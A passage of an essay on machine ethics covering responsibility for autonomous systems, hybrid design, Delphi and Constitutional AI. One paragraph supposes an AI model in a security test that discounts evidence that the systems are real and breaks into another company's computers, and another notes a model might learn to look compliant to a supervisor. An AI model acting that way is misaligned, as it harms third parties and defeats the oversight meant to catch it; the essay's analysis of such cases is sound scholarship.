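Patrick Hew makes a stronger claim in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014). He argues that a machine built with foreseeable technology has no responsibility for its behaviour and that humans keep all of it.

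Hew starts with a mousetrap, which nobody would praise or blame. People supplied its rule, which is to snap shut when the pressure on the trigger is high enough. For any system, one can ask what supplied its rules, then what supplied the rules of that supplier, and so on. If every such chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it.

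A learning program can change its own rules, but in the systems Hew examined, a fixed program written by a human controls how it does so. A neural network's rules also come from humans if humans determine its connections by training it. For its rules to originate in itself rather than in an outside human, a system would have to rewrite the mechanisms that produce them. Hew does not call this impossible, and he advises ethicists to watch for it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) similarly hold in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that the designer of a learning agent retains strong moral responsibility, even if the agent can modify all its rules.

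Hew rules out the machine from Sparrow's three candidates for trial, leaving the programmer and the commander, but he doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them. His conclusion about machines is also more secure than his conclusion about people, because even if a machine deserves no blame, some person may not deserve all of it. Hew gives responsibility to whoever supplied the rules without asking what they could have foreseen, so he cannot distinguish careless bridge builders from careful ones whose bridge collapses in freak rain. To hold sane adults responsible, he also has to propose that they help supply their own rules. A critic could ask why a machine with enough experience wouldn't do the same.

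### Designing for responsibility

In their 2009 book, Allen and Wallach wrote that questions about accountability after the event are important but do not provide obvious solutions to the main technical challenge of building artificial moral agents. Danielson disagreed in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He thought rules about responsibility could determine what engineers should be trying to build.

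Danielson's example is the data recorder, or "black box". At the time, aircraft had them and trucks increasingly did, but few private cars did, although car accidents killed far more people. Danielson attributed the difference to ownership. A company that owns a fleet of trucks may want a record of what its drivers do, but a private motorist has little reason to buy a device that could provide evidence against him in court. An engineer who only built a sturdy, accurate recorder would have missed this part of the problem.

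This is a more practical answer to the charge of abdication than any definition of "agent". People can hold someone responsible only if they can find out what happened, and the person best placed to install a recorder may be the one with the most to lose from it. An engineer who had headed a department for over thirty years put the point more bluntly in a comment on Allen's forum. He expected company lawyers and public relations consultants to make all these decisions, with liability as their first concern. If he is right, changing the law would do more than persuading engineers to read ethics.

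Danielson also objected that the book's emphasis on autonomy draws attention away from simpler solutions. Dilemmas about whom to run over do not arise for lifts, because their shafts keep people out of the way. Surgical robots can work because surgeons control them closely. For machines that need some independence, he suggested dogs as a better model than human adults. People trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, but the owners remain responsible.

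### Trusting the machine too much

A person can be formally responsible without exercising any judgement. Allen told the Carnegie Council that the word "abdication" in the chapter's title hints at this problem. Someone who receives advice from a complicated system may not know when to reject it. If the advice has usually been good, the user may be "lulled into a false sense of security" and assume it will stay good.

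Allen thought that a machine's explanations might help users less than regular reminders of how little they understand it. "Just throw a curveball from time to time", he suggested. Doing this with real patients would be dangerous, but a simulator would avoid the problem. Allen asked why Tesla drivers do not practise on simulated software failures, the way pilots train for difficult situations. He suspected that neither Tesla nor its customers wanted such training.

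People also adapt to machines without noticing. A friend of Allen's was impressed by a Google program that guessed what she was drawing, because it seemed to improve as she played. The program was not learning during the game. It showed her drawings it had recognised, and she began to draw more like them. Wallach pointed out that people can become scapegoats because they adapt in this way. When a rigid machine fails, others blame the human who was supposed to compensate for it, and then propose giving the machine more autonomy, which makes its next action harder for humans to predict. Too much responsibility can fall on the nearest person, while the people who designed the arrangement escape it.

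### Wallach on autonomous weapons

Wallach later opposed autonomous weapons altogether. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control quoted his argument in *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*. He argued that machines that pick targets and initiate force are, like rape and biological weapons, *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He wrote that machines lack discrimination and empathy and cannot weigh civilian casualties against military objectives, and that delegating life and death decisions to them is immoral because they cannot be held responsible. Allen had been more hopeful in 2010. He expected missteps but was encouraged that the US Army and Navy were paying for research on ethical behaviour in robots.

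Wallach's position is compatible with building AMAs for other purposes, but his case that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, or wrong in themselves, is incomplete. Machines might one day distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh casualties well, so their failure to do so now does not show that the weapons are wrong in themselves. The argument from responsibility would apply even to excellent machines, but Simpson and Müller's answer applies to it too, since the people who deploy a weapon can be responsible when the weapon cannot. Wallach also proposed a principle that machines "should not be making decisions that are harmful to humans". Taken literally, it would rule out the automated refusals of credit and medical treatment that he and Allen had hoped to make more humane.

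### When people and machine are both at fault

It helps to assess the people and the machine separately. For example, suppose a company tests an AI model's computer security skills by asking it to break into systems that the company describes as simulated. Somebody has set up the test wrongly, and the systems are real. The model comes across signs of this, discounts them and carries on until it has broken into another company's computers.

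The people made the first mistakes. They gave the model a task that would be harmful outside a simulation, failed to isolate the test, and supplied false information about the systems. If the model had had no evidence against that information, it would be hard to find fault with anything but the set-up.

But the model did have evidence that real people might be affected, and it discounted that evidence instead of changing course. In Allen and Wallach's terms, this was a failure of functional morality.

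Proper isolation would have kept the model out of other people's systems, and a more cautious model might have stayed out even without it. Engineers would therefore have reason to fix both the isolation and the model. Johnson and Hew would still hold people responsible, including those who trained the model, and the model's recklessness would not excuse the faulty set-up. Danielson's point about recorders also applies, because the company that holds the test records would be investigating its own product.

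## Are such machines needed, and can they be built?

An engineer who wants a machine to take harm into account needs a way to get moral considerations into it. Allen and Wallach distinguish top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods, and think only a hybrid is likely to work.

In top-down design, programmers turn a moral theory or a list of principles into a procedure a computer can follow. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and she refuses. A utilitarian robot would list its options, such as waiting, reminding her again or calling her doctor. It would estimate the good and harm likely to follow from each and choose the option with the best expected total. A Kantian robot would check whether everyone could act on the rule behind each option without contradiction.

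Allen and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because the consequences of an action have no obvious end, so a computer cannot add them all up, and because philosophers' principles often support incompatible actions or none at all. Engineers might instead treat ethics as a set of constraints, some absolute and some that can give way to other goals. But a machine built this way behaves well only in the kinds of situation its designers predicted, and the argument for functional morality began with situations they had not predicted.

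In bottom-up design, engineers collect examples of patients refusing medicine and people's judgements about what the robot should have done, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match those judgements. Alternatively, they let many versions of a program compete and keep those that behave best. Neither method requires anyone to state what makes a refusal worth respecting. However, Allen and colleagues pointed out that growing up does not reliably make people moral, so training may not be reliable for machines either. A machine that has only learned habits also has no principle for identifying the bad ones.

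A hybrid combines learning with principles that can correct it. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give two early examples. The Andersons' medical adviser combines a few given duties with weights learned from experts, and another of their systems, EthEl, dealt with patients who refuse medicine. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots starts with the laws of war as constraints. A second component can only make these constraints stricter, based on the results of the robot's actions.

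Other early work was more exploratory. Allen and colleagues mentioned a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, and the "virtuous robots" designed for simulated games by Danielson, who later reviewed the book. By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 48 ethical machines in the research literature, including both working systems and designs detailed enough to build.

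### A failure of imagination?

Wallach told the Carnegie Council that people had accused him and Allen of "a failure of imagination" for saying little about machines at least as intelligent as humans. Some AI researchers expected to build general intelligence within five to fifteen years and thought it would make the book's doubts irrelevant. Wallach replied that he and Allen were more concerned with the unpredictable machines already in use.

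This is a good reason to start with limited machines, but it doesn't show that methods designed for them will work on much more capable ones. Allen and Wallach were also less neutral about the future than they claimed. In 2006 they and Smit wrote that they were "not futurists", yet in the same article they assured readers that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people. Formosa and Ryan think the prospect of superhuman AI may strengthen the case for machine ethics, since it would be prudent to learn how to give machines ethical constraints before anyone builds such an AI.

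Allen admitted that the book had misjudged some technology. It described the poor state of speech recognition, and within about 18 months Apple had put Siri on the iPhone. His own remarks in the conversation, apparently from spring 2022, are now also out of date. He said that GPT-3, then a leading language model, rambled, contradicted itself and could not edit its own work, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could stay on a task through interruptions. Models in 2026 revise their own drafts and carry out long software projects. The critics were right that Allen and Wallach should have thought more about such systems, but the arrival of these systems has made their question about unsupervised machines more pressing.

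### Six reasons for building them

In 2019 the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building AMAs and rejected all of them. Formosa and Ryan defend the project against this critique. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) also defend it in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, but they answer separately and often disagree with one another.

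The first reason given for building AMAs is that they are inevitable. Allen and colleagues had called designing them "necessary and inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally important situation without having a moral role. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. If every machine that could hurt someone had to be an AMA, toasters would have to be AMAs too. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in the 2019 group, agrees that AMAs are not inevitable. He noted that the only explicitly ethical machines were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

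The critics are right on this point. Fabio Fossa, another member of the group, makes a better argument that does not depend on inevitability. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, fully automating it leaves that judgement to the machine, whether or not the designers have prepared the machine for it, though people can still decide not to automate the task.

The second reason is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think safe machines are enough, just as a lift door needs a sensor to stop it closing on people but doesn't need ethics. Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough when a machine could rescue someone, must choose whose safety comes first, or faces a conflict between safety and another value. Fossa imagines a robot that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind who has decided to stop eating. The robot is safe in that it doesn't injure her, but many people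 would consider what it does wrong.

This answer shows that a safe machine may not be a moral one, but it does not show that the machine should decide alone, because the robot could stop and call a nurse. Formosa and Ryan accept this, and recommend AMAs only where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their favourite example is a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. The car has no time to ask anyone, but Alejandro Rosas, also in the group, thinks the law should settle such choices in advance, which would require only operational morality.

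Formosa and Ryan treat complexity as a separate reason to build moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where unpredictable machines operate. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, for example, but it can only play Go. Robbins later compared this approach to a dishwasher, which cannot hit anyone because it works inside a box. Formosa and Ryan object that confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave people everywhere else exposed to more dangerous human drivers. This objection assumes that self-driving cars are safer, and until someone has shown that they are, restriction seems the better policy.

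Public trust is a weaker reason, and Formosa and Ryan concede that it favours neither side. A bomb that might not explode if it detects a child may be better than a simple bomb, but it is harder to predict. Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would increase trust and says that only field trials could settle the question. He would rather have a care robot that can answer "why did you just do that?"

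The fourth reason is that AMAs could prevent people from using technology immorally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner, but whose car will not start if the driver has been drinking. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser lock would strand her regardless of the danger. But Erica Neely, a philosopher in the group, calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building AMAs, since people can misuse almost any object. Winfield adds that AMAs create a new opportunity for misuse. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by altering less than one line of code. The critics are right to reject this reason.

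The fifth reason, that machines could be morally better than people, divides the defenders most. The Andersons and Rosas point out that evolution made humans favour themselves and their own groups, and that engineers need not copy this bias. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that emotion may be necessary for good judgement, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car could consider moral reasons in an emergency when a human driver could only react by instinct, but this does not show that the car would weigh those reasons well. Winfield says his experiments, in which a robot faced a balanced dilemma, show that it is a fallacy to think robots resolve dilemmas better than humans. His robots were too simple to show what later machines might do, so this reason remains unproven.

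Finally, building AMAs might help people to understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that researchers should study human psychology instead, but researchers can do both. The Andersons claim that their medical program found a principle in experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. This argument justifies laboratory research but gives no reason to use the resulting machines in hospitals. Winfield builds ethical robots to learn how moral behaviour works, but is sceptical about using them in the real world.

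### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen, put a program called Delphi online. Visitors could describe any situation and receive a moral verdict. Wallach, who mistakenly credited it to OpenAI, considered it the first serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgements, though this seems unfair to the Andersons' earlier work.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain how Delphi works in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They combined four existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly by educated white Americans doing paid online work. They used this collection to train a language model with 11 billion parameters that already had some training in common-sense reasoning. Delphi learned to respond to context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing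 a bear to save a child is acceptable, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

Delphi agreed with the human judges on 92.8% of the examples from the collection that it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. It reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples. It also learned more from situations with details, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than from bare actions such as "speaking". Training on a mixture of both kinds produced better results than training on a set of bare actions seven times as large.

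Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not give language models enough moral sense, and that they need explicit moral teaching. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. GPT-3 scored 82.8% after the researchers showed it some examples, which was higher than GPT-4's score without any, so much of the gap may reflect familiarity with how these particular judges answer. The models are also several generations old. Above all, the test measures agreement with the judges, who may be wrong.

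When Delphi was opened to the public, visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts and to approve of genocide if it saved enough people. It also condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and later it required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Allen and the philosopher Brett Karlan reported in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. When Allen described the Delphi project to the program, it rated the project unacceptable.

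Allen and Karlan thought this should not have surprised anyone who remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw within a day because of its racist and sexist posts. Their deeper objection was that Delphi was purely bottom-up. Its developers dismissed the use of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic", and showed no awareness of two decades of arguments that neither a top-down nor a bottom-up approach would be enough alone.

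In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues still defend a bottom-up approach. They argue that machines struggle to apply abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also argue that using many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values, although choosing whose judgements to collect is itself a choice about values. But they now accept that a model trained only on a crowd's opinions will absorb the crowd's prejudices. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's moral judgements and later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements. They have come to agree with Allen that machine morality will benefit from both bottom-up modelling and top-down constraints.

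### Have language models become the hybrid?

Current language models learn from both examples and written principles. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, which is bottom-up learning on a scale that Allen and Wallach did not discuss. Developers then train it to behave in particular ways, often by having people compare its answers. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI, which adds written principles at this stage. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers use its preferences to train it further.

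The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude mostly explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, it leaves Claude to judge how to apply those values. Allen and colleagues had asked in 2006 whether engineers should treat moral constraints as hard or soft, and Anthropic's constitution has a few hard ones and many soft ones.

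This is a hybrid in how the model learns, but it is less clear whether it is a hybrid in how the model acts. Arkin's robot is supposed to check each action against its rules before acting, whereas training turns principles into tendencies, which may fail in an unfamiliar situation. Allen wanted learned responses together with a "top-down reflective capacity". A model that reasons in writing before it acts can apply a principle explicitly, so it has something like this capacity if the written reasoning determines what it does.

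Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, doubts that a model's explanation always reflects how it reached its answer, since the model may construct the explanation afterwards. He is also sceptical about putting a separate rule-based program in charge of a language model, because the model might learn to look compliant and a rigid program could not keep up with a much more capable model. These are serious objections to relying on such a supervisor alone, but they are weaker objections to having one at all, because even a simple program can block a payment above a fixed limit.

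### Ten criteria

Allen, Varner and Zinser's Moral Turing Test was an early attempt to define success for a moral machine. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that behaving like a human might be too low a standard. A machine could also fail the test by behaving noticeably better than people do.

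Brophy proposes ten criteria for language models in morally important roles. He assumes that the models have no real moral agency and considers only how they behave, which he treats as functional morality. A system should stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses (moral concordance), notice what matters in a particular case (context sensitivity), keep to its values across cases (normative integrity) and recognise reasonable disagreement (metaethical awareness). It should also resist manipulation (systemic resilience), accept correction (corrigibility), give useful though incomplete insight into its decisions (partial transparency) and work without constant supervision (functional autonomy). The last two criteria are moral imagination, which includes the ability to criticise bad norms, and trustworthiness, which depends largely on the other criteria.

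Delphi's 92.8% measured little of what is on the list, since agreement with a group of judges is at most part of moral concordance. The criteria can also conflict. In Brophy's example, a model trained on writing from the slave-owning American South might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. Such a model would agree very well with the people around it, but moral imagination would require it to disagree with them.

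Two of the criteria are questionable. Allen and Wallach treat autonomy as a reason why a machine needs moral sensitivity, whereas Brophy counts it as an achievement, so a system could improve its score by working with less supervision. He also accepts "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what caused it. Such an explanation could help a user decide whether to accept the decision, but it would mislead an investigator who needed to find out why the system had harmed someone. Brophy admits that many of the criteria are hard to measure, and he illustrates them with hypothetical scenarios about a self-driving bus. They are therefore closer to a research agenda than to a test a company could run before releasing a product.

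### From moral machines to human wisdom

After the book, Allen and Wallach became more interested in how people and machines work together. Wallach told the Carnegie Council that writing it had shown them how many abilities go into moral decisions and how far computers were from having them. Johnson's criticism also influenced them. Wallach came to think of intelligence as collective, not the property of a single person or machine. Hard ethical decisions often need several kinds of intelligence, though he warned that bringing these together does not mean they will cooperate.

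Allen and Karlan began a project on "machine wisdom", which is mainly about the wisdom of people. They use "wisdom" to mean understanding the limits of one's own knowledge, including how well one understands a system and where it might fail unexpectedly. Allen said that philosophers often set the standard for wisdom so high that hardly anyone could meet it, while psychologists tend to reduce it to expertise in a particular field. On the psychologists' view, a helicopter pilot could be wise without ever asking whether there should be helicopters. He and Karlan wanted a conception between these two that developers and users could learn.

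They look for places to apply wisdom at every stage of a product's life, from the first idea to design, programming, marketing and everyday use. Karlan, who read technology companies' websites for the project, told Pittwire that marketing material "essentially becomes a handbook" for the businesses that buy these systems. A customer who learns about a product from an advertisement is unlikely to learn where it fails.

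Allen did not think it would be enough to put representatives of different groups in a room with the developers. He cited the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that under the right conditions, people with detailed knowledge of a shared resource can manage it fairly and for the long term, often better than distant legislators could. He thought something similar would have to happen with technology. The comparison is more encouraging for a hospital whose nurses and patients help decide how its software is used than for a chatbot whose users live all over the world, share no local knowledge and have little say in how its maker runs it.

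Allen still considered building better machines "a big component of what has to be done", as long as people understood the machines' limits.
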